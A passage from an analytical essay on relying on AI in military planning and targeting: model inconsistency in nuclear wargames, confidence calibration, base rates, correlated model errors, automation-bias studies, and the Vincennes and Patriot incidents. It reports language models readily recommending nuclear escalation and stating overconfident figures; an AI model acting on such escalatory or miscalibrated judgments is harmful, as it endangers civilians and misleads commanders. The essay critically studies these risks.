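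The lack of real stakes in wargames is a problem for human players too. People in Schneider's cyber wargames were also willing to attack an enemy's nuclear arsenal. Payne suggests that the models may cross the nuclear threshold so readily because they lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. This is plausible, but games between models can't test it.

Researchers can check whether a model is consistent without knowing the right answer. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times with the options in random order. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model recommends a nuclear threat three times and no escalation twice on the same facts, at least two of the five recommendations are wrong, unless both options are equally good. A staff officer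 who asks only once cannot tell whether the model would answer differently the next time.

A language model that changes its answer when asked again lacks the consistency that helps formulas beat experts, so supporters can't cite Grove and colleagues' results as evidence for chatbots. Some of the inconsistency can be fixed. Jensen and colleagues ran the models at a setting that allows random variation, and a headquarters could ask a question twenty times and see how much the answers vary. But consistent answers can still be bad, and nobody has tested whether generals, given the same scenarios five times each, would also change their answers, as they might.

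Simulations can also show which factors influence a model's recommendations. CISS describes an experiment with 640 scenarios of military intervention, each run 100 times on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The estimated chance of victory and domestic support most strongly affected whether a model recommended intervention, and each had roughly twice the effect of civilian deaths, military casualties, economic costs or international condemnation. A government should know these weights before it asks a model for advice, whether or not it agrees with them. If optimistic staff enter an inflated chance of victory, the model is more likely to recommend intervention, and its recommendation may look like independent support for their optimism.

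### People and AI together

In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with an AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better on its own. Combining them tended to worsen results on decisions and improve them when the task was to create something, such as a text. Adding the AI helped where people were better than the AI, but adding people made the results worse where the AI was better.

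Suppose an AI answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, an officer answers 70% correctly, and their errors are unrelated. Both are right on 63% of the questions and both are wrong on 3%. They disagree on the remaining 34%, with the AI right on 27% and the officer on 7%. If they work as a team and settle disagreements by tossing a coin, they get 63% + 17% = 80% right, which is better than the officer alone but worse than the AI alone. To beat the AI, the team must choose the right side in more than 79% of disagreements. A team that always knew whom to believe would reach 97%, so any gain over the AI alone depends on knowing when to override it.

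Most of those experiments used tasks with a correct answer, often known to the researchers in advance, and few involved anything like a military staff. There is little evidence from staffs. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025, and they call their evidence anecdotal. In the first exercise, a team planning a campaign in the Pacific used Donovan, a system from Scale AI, the company that co-wrote the nuclear benchmark. Donovan ran on GPT-4o, now an old model. It proposed a plan that looked sound but did not account for limits on resources. The players realised this half an hour into the game, but one of them still answered, "The machine said it was okay." They nearly lost the game because they were slow to change the plan.

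Wilcox and Metcalf advise planners to think a problem through before they give it to the software. This takes time, but it gives a team its own plan to compare with the software's, and the team can then examine the points where the two differ.

In Wilcox and Metcalf's second exercise, student strategists drew up an American response to a Chinese cyber attack. Their proposal was far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation, but neither the students nor the software mentioned Taiwan. Wilcox and Metcalf take this as a sign that such models can't reason about unprecedented situations, but the evidence is weak because the scenario didn't mention Taiwan and the students missed it too. The lead facilitator noticed the omission, having seen student proposals leave out Taiwan ever since it faded from the news.

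## What a machine's confidence figure is worth

People who work with software do best when they know which of its answers to believe. A confidence figure can help them decide, but how much it helps depends on how the software produces it and on whether anyone has compared past figures with what turned out to be true.

### Where the number comes from

An image classifier computes a raw score for each possible label. Suppose the scores for one building are 4 for "command post", 1.5 for "shop" and 0.5 for "school". A function called softmax raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which gives 54.6, 4.5 and 1.6. It then divides each result by their total, 60.7, so the share for "command post" is 54.6/60.7, or 90%. The three shares add up to 100%, as probabilities do, but the calculation doesn't measure how often such labels have been right. For this reason, *Harnessing Adversarial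 Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) warns that the top softmax value isn't a true probability of being correct.

The classifier can divide its confidence only among the labels on its list. If the list has no "relief agency", a 90% score for "command post" may mean only that the building looks more like a command post than like a shop or a school.

Engineers can correct the confidence figure with temperature scaling, described in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023). They divide every raw score by the same number, the temperature, before applying softmax. With a temperature of 2, the share for "command post" falls from 90% to 68%, but the label stays the same. They choose the temperature by testing different values on labelled images not used in training and selecting the one that best matches confidence to accuracy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found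 that advances in network design had reduced mistakes but made confidence less trustworthy, and that this simple correction was often the most effective.

A language model produces its figure differently. If a user asks how sure it is, it generates "90%" piece by piece, as it does the rest of its text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that such a model has learned how people express certainty without learning how often they are right. Fluent wording is worth even less than a stated number, because a phrase such as "strong indications point to a command post" gives no rate that a tester could compare with results. The model can write that phrase just as fluently when the building actually houses a relief agency.

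Developers can also read the probability the model assigns to each next piece of text, but that measures how likely the words are to come next, not how likely the claim is to be true. Once a model has written that the answer should be C, C becomes a very likely next word even if it is wrong. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that instead reads a model's internal estimate of its accuracy and adjusts the stated confidence to match, which improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. A headquarters that rents a commercial model usually can't do this, because the company doesn't give it access to the model's internals.

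### Comparing confidence with results

To work out a Brier score, where lower is better, testers count a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0, square the gap between that outcome and the stated probability, and take the mean of the squares. Here are four invented claims that a building is a command post:

| Building | Stated probability | Command post? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | Yes | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
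| B | 80% | Yes | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 |
| C | 60% | No | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |
| D | 90% | No | (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 |

The gaps add up to 1.22, so the score is 1.22/4, or about 0.31. Someone who knew nothing and answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Building D accounts for two-thirds of the total. If the system had given it 60% instead of 90%, the score would have been 0.19, although the label would still have been wrong.

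The Brier score, on which lower is better, rewards honest probabilities. A system that is right three times in four gets its best expected score, about 0.19, by stating 75%. It would get 0.21 by stating 90% and 0.25 by stating 100%.

A low Brier score doesn't prove that a system is useful. In a district where five of a thousand buildings house a command post, software that gave every building a 0.5% chance would be perfectly calibrated and would score 0.005, but it would never single out a command post. Because the score depends partly on how rare the target is, two Brier scores are comparable only if they come from the same questions.

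Testers therefore also group claims by stated confidence and count how many in each group were true. This takes a lot of cases. Out of 20 claims at 90%, a well-calibrated system should get about 18 right, but about 13% of the time it will get 16 or fewer by chance. So 16 correct claims can't show whether the system is well calibrated or is right only 80% of the time. With 2,000 claims the difference would be clear, but testers would have to find out what was in 2,000 buildings.

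### When real targets are rare

The following numbers are invented. A region has 10,000 sites, of which 500 are military. The software finds 90% of the military sites and wrongly flags 5% of the civilian ones.

| | Flagged as military | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military sites | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Civilian sites | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
| All sites | 925 | 9,075 | 10,000 |

The software classifies 9,475 of the 10,000 sites correctly, or roughly 95%. Yet 475 of its 925 flags, just over half, are on civilian sites. This is because there are nineteen times as many civilian sites, where the 5% error rate applies, as military sites, where the 90% success rate applies. An official who told a minister that the system was "95% accurate" would be telling the truth, but the minister would probably misunderstand it. Software that labelled every site civilian would be right slightly more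 often, on exactly 95% of sites, but would find no military ones.

A confidence figure can hide the same problem. Suppose engineers calibrated a classifier on test images, half of which showed command posts. There, a label at 90% was right nine times for every time it was wrong. The district with five command posts among a thousand buildings has 199 other buildings for every command post, while the test had one. If the buildings look the same as they did in the test, there will be nine true labels for every 199 false ones, so labels the classifier still reports at 90% will be right only about 4% of the time.

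Supporters can fairly reply that staffs don't run the software on every site. If intercepted radio signals first narrow the search to 1,000 sites, of which 400 are military, the same software flags 360 military sites and 30 civilian ones, so 92% of its flags are right. The software is much more useful in this narrow search, but a headquarters that is pleased with the results and extends it to the whole region will get many more wrong flags.

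### When conditions change

*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, from the news site Defense One, reports that an experimental American program was badly overconfident on unfamiliar images. The program had learned to recognise a single surface-to-surface missile seen at an oblique angle. Testers then had it look for several missiles in data from another sensor, which viewed them from almost directly overhead. Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, said the program was right perhaps 25% of the time but was 90% confident in its answers. If it gave 90% on every case, its Brier score would have been about 0.61, much worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% throughout.

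Simpson blamed the training data. His figures are a spoken summary of one test of an experimental program, and he didn't say how many images the test involved. The 25% comes from that test, though Military Times, which dates the case to 2021, describes it as accuracy "in real conditions".

Research on other images shows the same kind of failure. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) found that classifiers' calibration errors were much larger on an unfamiliar kind of picture, such as sketches instead of photographs, than on the kind they were trained on. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examined models for satellite and other overhead imagery. Temperature scaling fitted on clean images couldn't correct for changes absent from those images. Combining several models helped only partly and multiplied the computation required.

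*Beyond Accuracy* also tested a common safeguard, in which software handles the cases where its confidence score is high and passes on the rest. This can't catch an error with a high score, because the software never passes that case on. The researchers didn't retrain the main networks for each task, so a force that did might get better results. Still, the finding is evidence against sending only low-scoring targets to an analyst, especially in the first weeks of a war somewhere new.

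The commander cannot easily see that conditions have changed. In the opinion piece *Military AI*, Oktenli notes that a confidence score of 87% looks the same on a screen whether or not the system has been validated for the case at hand, and people tend to defer to it either way. He wants every score to come with the conditions for which it is valid, and wants the system's authority to shrink when a case falls outside them. Software can easily record that its developers tested it only on desert images taken in summer, but it is harder to detect a change that nobody listed. *Beyond Accuracy* found signs of such changes inside the networks, but it is still unclear whether engineers can turn those signs into reliable confidence figures.

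### When the enemy changes the picture

Russian forces in Ukraine have painted trucks with bold black and white stripes. A person can easily see that these are trucks, but the stripes may lower a classifier's score because few trucks in its training images look like that. RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* quotes Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas, who says developers would have to retrain the classifier on thousands of images of painted vehicles, and the Russians could then change the pattern. According to Infobae's *Cómo esconderse de los drones asesinos* (2026) ("How to Hide from Killer Drones"), the advantage of any one pattern is likely to be temporary.

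A decoy may get a high confidence score, but an analyst can still see its label and doubt it. Paint that lowers a real truck's score may keep the truck off the analyst's screen. Developers could make the classifier less strict so that it accepts odd-looking trucks, but it might then also accept civilian vehicles, which share the roads where Ukrainian drones look for targets. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that a classifier trained on military buses shouldn't learn to generalise to school buses.

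There is little evidence on how well these deceptions work. UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* relays reports of dummies in uniform beside mock machine guns and says there are no reliable data on their effect. War on the Rocks' *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* urges armies to aim deception at the whole automated chain from sensor to decision. Its author, who founded a company that makes decoys, describes fooling Russian soldiers with a fake radio call but acknowledges that he has not observed the effect on classifiers. A tester who wants to know how far to trust a confidence score in war should therefore have a hostile team try to fool the software, and repeat the exercise as the enemy's methods change.

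### When the records are old

A classifier can be right about everything in a picture and still contribute to a wrong strike if the target record is out of date. Suppose a headquarters holds 1,000 target records, and 2% are out of date because a barracks has become a clinic or an office has moved. Then 20 records are wrong, whatever the confidence score, and nobody knows which ones. If software matches buildings to their records with 99% accuracy, and its errors are unrelated to the outdated records, the match and the record will both be right in about 97% of cases. Better software could raise this to 98% at most. To do better than that, somebody has to check the records, perhaps starting with those checked least recently.

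The American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999 shows how this can happen without any AI. The CIA's director told Congress in *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999) that officers had the street address of the Yugoslav military supply headquarters they wanted to strike, but not its coordinates. One officer estimated the position from maps, using a land navigation method too imprecise for air strikes, and mistakenly picked the embassy, about 300 metres from the real target.

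Staff then searched several databases for embassies, hospitals and other protected places nearby. The embassy had moved in 1996, but every database that listed it still had the old address, about four miles away. American officials had visited the new building, and some CIA employees knew where it was, but nobody reviewing the target asked them. The director explained that analysts had built the databases "to catalog targets not non-targets", so embassies got little attention. The same neglect could affect a relief agency's winter office. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* links the strike on a school in Minab during the Iran war to failures in ageing databases.

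An intelligence officer remembered that the supply headquarters was a block away from the chosen building, and three days before the strike he telephoned the task force in Naples. He later found information that supported his doubt but left for training before he could pass it on. When he returned on the day of the strike, the aircraft was already on its way. He didn't know that the building was an embassy, but his doubt about its identity was reason enough to check the target again.

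### When agreement comes from one source

The Belgrade target passed several reviews, but the reviewers compared its coordinates with an entry that an analyst had made from the same mistaken location. The CIA director called this process "circular". Each check made the target look safer without adding any information about the building.

A second check is valuable if its errors are independent. In the example with 10,000 sites, suppose another system with the same error rates examines the 925 flagged sites. If its errors are unrelated to the first system's, it will confirm 405 military sites and about 24 civilian ones, so 94% of the confirmed flags will be right. If it uses the same images and makes the same mistakes, it will confirm all 925 and just over half will still be wrong, although the commander sees two systems agree in both cases.

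Checks that all rely on the same outdated records cannot catch the errors in them, however many checks there are. Suppose three systems each make their own mistakes 10% of the time, independently. All three will be wrong together in one case in a thousand. If they also share a database with 2% of its entries out of date, they will all be wrong in about 2.1% of cases. Adding a hundred more systems that use the same database would not bring that figure below 2%, but phoning someone who has been inside the building could.

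Buying language models from different companies only partly protects against shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. When two models in a set of 71 were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

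To illustrate with invented accuracy figures, suppose two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions. If their errors were independent and they chose wrong answers at random, an answer they agreed on would be right 98% of the time. Now suppose they are both wrong on 15% of questions and choose the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, as Kim and colleagues' models did. They then agree on the right answer for 75% of questions and on a wrong one for 9%, so their agreed answers are right 75/84, or 89%, of the time. This is better than one model's 80%, but an agreed answer is more than five times as likely to be wrong as a staff officer would expect if he treated the models as independent.

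A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the combined answers of fifteen models were 84.3% correct, while the best model alone scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote often failed to select it. People taking an exam also share errors, because the same wrong answers tempt them. A staff can reduce shared errors by choosing reviewers who know different things, which is hard to do with models trained on much the same text.

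### How overconfident language models are

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions, including science trivia, logic problems from a law school entrance test, and questions about whether an answer was made up. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. Their confidence was too high on hard sets, such as the logic problems, and too low on some easy ones.

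One set isolated the effect of difficulty. The researchers gave each model a person's sex and a minimum age, asked it to guess the age at death, and asked how likely its guess was to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The real probabilities came from American life tables. For the one-year range, the models' confidence averaged 34.2%, while the real chance was 9.6%. For the twenty-year range, their confidence averaged 80.5%, while the real chance was 92%. The table gives averages over all the ranges for six of the models.

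| Model | Stated confidence | Real chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 79.8% | 53.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72.0% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4o | 59.8% | 54.5% |
| o3 | 54.1% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.4% | 53.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.8% | 54.0% |

The first three are chat models, and the others are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. All six guessed about equally well, so accuracy doesn't explain the difference in their confidence. These questions suit a test of calibration because the answers follow from published tables, which the models may have seen in training. No such tables exist for an enemy's intentions, so even the reasoning models' good results are weak evidence about strategic advice.

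ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested fifteen somewhat newer models on 200 private questions with four options each. The questions covered spatial puzzles, exact arithmetic, the wording of well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both with a Brier score of 0.103. Someone who guessed at random and always stated 25% would score 0.1875. Five of the fifteen models did worse than that, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last at 0.367, although it was one of Google's most recent models.

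A buyer therefore can't infer good calibration from a release date or a company's name. Smaller, cheaper models did worse than larger ones from the same family, so a headquarters that switches to a fast model to save time should repeat its confidence tests. ffrench-Constant and colleagues also conclude that the most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated, but the evidence for this is weak at the top of the ranking, where the two models' scores are equal to three decimal places. None of the test questions involved military intelligence, and companies have released newer models since.

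### How overconfident officials are

One human volunteer also took the ConfidenceBench test, with internet access and a minute per question, and scored 0.105, about the same as the best models. One volunteer can't represent people in general, let alone officers. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) provides much better evidence on officers. Friedman surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO members and partners, who estimated the chances that statements about world affairs were true. One statement was that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

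When these officials gave a statement a 90% chance, it was true 57% of the time. When they were completely certain that a statement was true or false, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of them would have done better by answering 50% to everything. Their verbal estimates were no more reliable, since 32% of the statements they called "almost certain" were false.

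They also tended to favor whichever possibility the question named. Friedman asked some officials how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS, and others how likely it was that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. Across 280 questions of this kind, the average answers to the two versions added up to 110% instead of 100%. An analyst asked whether the one label on her screen is right may make the same mistake, which is another reason for her to form her own view first.

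The officials answered quickly, without the research or discussion that real decisions should get, so the survey measures their first impressions. Careful work can produce very different results. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts that found the analysts underconfident. But a commander with twelve minutes to decide is in a situation closer to that of the surveyed officials than to that of a team writing a careful forecast.

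Officials and models answered different questions, so these results can't show which group is better calibrated. They do show that distrusting a machine's stated 90% confidence is no reason to trust an officer's.

Overconfidence can be partly corrected in people too. Friedman gave some officials a text that took about two minutes to read and explained that earlier participants had been far too certain. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who had not read it. Nearly all of the improvement came from greater caution. Much like temperature scaling on a classifier, the text pulled extreme figures towards the middle without adding any knowledge of the subject.

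## Whether human review catches the machine's errors

Officials who defend AI in targeting usually point out that a person checks its output before anyone fires. This protects civilians only if the person notices when the output is wrong and overrides it. Researchers have measured how often people do so, mostly with volunteers who had nothing at stake. Two accidents with older air-defence systems show what crews did when lives depended on their decisions.

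### Friendly or enemy aircraft

The largest of these experiments, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each one belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy's. They could tell from the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They practised on five pictures with feedback, then identified ten more with parts of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of seven or ten seconds.

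In most rounds, people received advice after giving their first answer and could then keep or change that answer. The advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. A label described the adviser as having "undergone extensive testing and training" for this task or as still being tested, but gave no percentage. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right, so advisers with the better label were wrong as often as the others.

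People who knew least about AI were slightly too inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn compare the pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate what they know. But only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both factual questions about AI correctly, so those at the top of the scale were mostly people who had used AI and heard a lot about it, and they may not have understood it well.

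Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a fair stand-in for the military here, because fairly junior personnel identify aircraft and have no obvious reason to do it differently from civilians. A later experiment suggests that these personnel do identify aircraft differently.

### Cadets and civilians

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

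| | Cadets | Similar civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, estimate from the regression | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| "Rejected" correct AI advice, share of trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was still being tested | 4.6% | 11.4% |

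The two rows on wrong advice measure the same behaviour against different totals. The lower rates are shares of all the trials analysed, including those in which the AI was right. The higher rates come from the regression, a statistical model that also adjusts for age, sex, practice score and attitudes to AI, and uses only the trials in which the AI was wrong. The AI was wrong in about half of all the trials analysed, so the higher rates are roughly double the lower ones. The higher rates are more useful to a commander, who wants to know how often a reviewer will follow the AI's advice when it is wrong.

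Those rates leave out cases in which the reviewer had already made the same mistake as the machine. If the cadets' first answers were right as often as they were during practice, 23% of them were wrong, and wrong advice would have confirmed those mistakes. Together with the 8% whom the advice misled, this means about 31% of the AI's errors would have got past the cadets. For the civilians, the total would be about 66%. These figures are rough, because the real rounds were harder than the practice and people may have improved as they went on. But they suggest that a reviewer's skill at the task matters at least as much as resistance to bad advice.

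The 44% rejection rate is probably inflated, though Kahn and colleagues conclude that people discount correct advice more readily than they accept incorrect advice. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so there should have been about 524 easier trials with AI advice. The analysis covers 516, nearly all of them, so it seems to include trials in which the cadet was already right, the AI agreed, and the cadet had no reason to change the answer. The researchers also warn that people may have kept an answer because they were confident in it, not because they distrusted the AI. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about algorithm aversion, and it can't show whether military training reduces that aversion.

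The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was labelled well tested, while the label made almost no difference to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-founded trust, which it would be in a force that tests its software honestly. In the experiment, though, the label had no bearing on whether the advice was right, so the cadets were responding to a claim they could not check. An accurate label could sway them just as much if the software had been tested in a desert but was being used in a forest.

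It is unclear why the cadets did better. They knew more about AI and were more sceptical of it, with more disagreeing than agreeing that AI is more accurate than people, while most civilians with an opinion agreed. But once the regression controlled for being a cadet, neither knowledge of AI nor attitudes to it predicted who would follow wrong advice. The difference may come from training, the kind of person who enters West Point, or timing, since the civilians took the test in 2022, before ChatGPT was widely known. On timing, Kahn and colleagues reply that the pictures had not changed and that most people still know little about AI. That is less convincing for young people with a university education, many of whom have since seen a chatbot make mistakes.

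Several features of the test probably make review look better than it would be in a headquarters:

- Everyone answered before seeing the advice, whereas an analyst often sees the software's label first.
- The figures on wrong advice come only from the easier rounds, in which the picture contained enough to work out the answer. A picture of a building rarely shows who is inside.
- The AI was wrong half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more of these errors when the automation is consistently accurate, and a force would hardly field a targeting tool that was wrong half the time.

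The cadets also lacked years of command experience, and fewer than half of those invited took part. Experienced officers might do better because they have seen more mistakes, or worse because they are used to relying on their staff. The test did not cover missed warnings, such as the software failing to mark a clinic on the map.

### Puzzles with a chatbot

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, of the Wharton School, tested a similar problem with a chatbot in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). Across three experiments, 1,372 people worked on puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In a classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people say ten. Participants could ask the chatbot for help, and hidden instructions, assigned at random, made it give either right or wrong answers.

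People consulted the chatbot in more than half of the trials. In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without a chatbot when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports accuracy of about 31% with bad advice, which implies about 46% for people working alone and 71% for those with good advice.

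Using the chatbot also made people more confident in their answers, even when it had misled them. So a reviewer's confidence that she has checked a target properly is poor evidence that she has.

The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* reports that people accepted wrong answers from the AI 80% of the time. This is compatible with a 15-point fall in accuracy because some people didn't consult the chatbot, and more than half of those working alone got the puzzles wrong anyway. The fall in accuracy better measures the harm that the bad advice did.

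Relying on the chatbot still improves average accuracy if it is right more than 37.5% (15/40) of the time, because accuracy rises 25 points when it is right and falls 15 when it is wrong. *Research finds AI users scarily willing to surrender their cognition to LLMs* (2026) reports that Shaw and Nave call such surrender "not inherently irrational", since a statistically superior system could give better results. However, the calculation treats every mistake as equally bad, and a commander who bombs a relief agency can't make up for it by being right about two other buildings.

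People who scored higher on tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, were better at resisting bad advice, as were people who enjoy thinking hard. People who trusted AI more were easier to mislead, whereas attitudes to AI made no clear difference in the regression on cadets and civilians. A force could reasonably consider such traits when choosing reviewers, although nobody has shown that people who score well on these tests make good targeting analysts.

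An article by Wharton Executive Education (2026) contrasts AI with human experts, who hesitate, qualify their advice and sometimes admit ignorance. These signals prompt listeners to question the advice. Under enough pressure, though, people can also stop giving these signals.

### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airliners and Iranian fighter jets. Seven minutes later, the cruiser fired two missiles and shot down the airliner, which had about 290 people on board.

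Kahn and colleagues blame the crew for rejecting a correct identification by Aegis, the ship's combat system. The official inquiry, the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), does not support this. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". The radar operators couldn't tell a large aircraft from a small one. One operator labelled the contact as unknown and presumed hostile, and a colleague later tagged it as an F-14 fighter.

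Aegis recorded the aircraft's altitude and transponder signals accurately. The ship's tapes show the aircraft climbing steadily to 13,500 feet, where the missiles hit it. Its transponder sent only a Mode III code, which airliners use, although Iranian military aircraft sometimes do too. The crew nevertheless reported an F-14 descending towards them.

The first error began when a separate device briefly showed a code in Mode II, a military mode, that the ship's intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. The device didn't follow the airliner automatically, and its operator had left it set to the airfield's range. It may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground, helped by atmospheric conditions that carried signals unusually far. The operator announced a possible F-14 on the internal network, and the crew kept using that label.

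The inquiry never fully explained the reports that the aircraft was descending. One of the sailors who made them had a display that would have shown it climbing. Two medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure of what is happening rejects information that doesn't fit.

*The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), written for the US Navy's history office, adds another explanation. The airliner's track number had changed from 4474 to 4131, and the computer had given the old number to an American jet descending towards its carrier. When the captain, William Rogers, asked about 4474, he got accurate information about the jet instead of the airliner. The tapes offer some support for this. They show an operator briefly calling up track 4474, which by then belonged to a distant aircraft flying at 448 knots. The ship later reported its target's speed as 445 knots, but the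 airliner had been flying at about 380.

Several people were in a position to catch the mistake. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats passed on the reports of a descent without looking at the readout in front of him. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, wrote that a quick look would have shown the altitude increasing. The officer testified that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable. Rogers was watching the gunboats on a large screen that could not show altitude in real time. Another officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard, and the engagement continued.

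The most useful check came from Commander David Carlson of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, who correctly concluded from the aircraft's steady climb and lack of fighter radar signals that it was an airliner. According to Cox, he didn't report this because he assumed that the Vincennes's Aegis radar gave it a better picture than his own. The usual account of the Vincennes, in which people ignored a machine that was right, leaves out that Carlson kept quiet partly because he trusted that machine.

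Rogers learned of the possible threat less than four minutes before he decided to fire. He had planned to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, but held off because it was giving off no radar signals. The extra time alone did not help. The reports he received during the delay came from the same team, which was already convinced that it was tracking an F-14.

The officials who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. Crowe doubted that it was decisive, while Crist thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on his combat system's data. Their judgements of blame deserve some caution because the military was investigating itself. It found no culpable conduct by the crew, and the first published version of its report left out that the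 cruiser had entered Iranian waters.

### The Patriot batteries

During the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot, an American missile-defence system, misclassified two coalition aircraft as incoming missiles and fired on them, killing three crew members. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* identifies the aircraft as an American and a British fighter. In a third incident, the crew of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and attacked it.

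The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the secretary of defence, found that the batteries ran on a largely automatic procedure and that the army had trained their operators to trust the software. This doesn't prove that the operators accepted the labels without thinking. The full report is classified, and the board concedes in its public summary that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes. But the operators had little help in spotting mistakes. The electronic system for telling friend from foe performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and links to other units were so weak that a battery could be "very much alone".

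The automatic procedure suited heavy missile attacks, when there is no time to discuss each contact. In this war, nine ballistic missiles threatened defended areas, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. If the software had one chance to make a mistake on each flight, and misread one aircraft in 10,000 as a missile, it would have reported about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. The true number of chances was much higher, since the board estimated that batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times.

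The procedure also had benefits. The batteries fired on all nine missiles, none of which caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. An operator who held fire to check each contact might have let one through. The board still wanted operators to have more control, because it expected future wars to involve missiles and aircraft in the same airspace.

| | Vincennes, 1988 | Patriot, 2003 |
|---|---|---|
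| What the machine provided | Accurate altitude, but no aircraft type | A wrong label: missile |
| What the operators relied on | One another's reports | Software they had been trained to trust |
| What could have exposed the error | The altitude readout, and USS Sides | The friend-or-foe system and links to other units, both weak |
| Changes that officials recommended | Clearer displays and confirmation of important reports | More operator control, and better identification and links |

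A general rule to trust the machine might have saved Flight 655, while a rule to trust the crew would not have. But trusting the machine contributed to the deaths of the three airmen. In both cases, the people deciding needed to check the claim of an attack against a source that hadn't helped produce it.

### When a second look helps

Horowitz and Kahn note earlier research suggesting that time pressure makes automation bias more likely. More time improves review only if the reviewer knows how to use it. On the Vincennes, the officer responsible for assessing air threats could have read the aircraft's altitude from his display in seconds, but he relied on his team's reports. A headquarters can assign a specific check to each kind of target, such as phoning the district's relief agencies before a strike on an office building, and then work out how long the check takes. If an attack leaves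 less time than that, human approval adds no protection, and the commander should treat the software's error rate as the error rate of the whole process.

The reviewer also needs information the software did not use. The cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide. An analyst who has only the picture the classifier labelled can catch little more than obvious errors. People with other information also need a reason to speak up. Carlson might have reported his doubt if the ships' procedure had required each captain to state his own assessment before hearing anyone else's.

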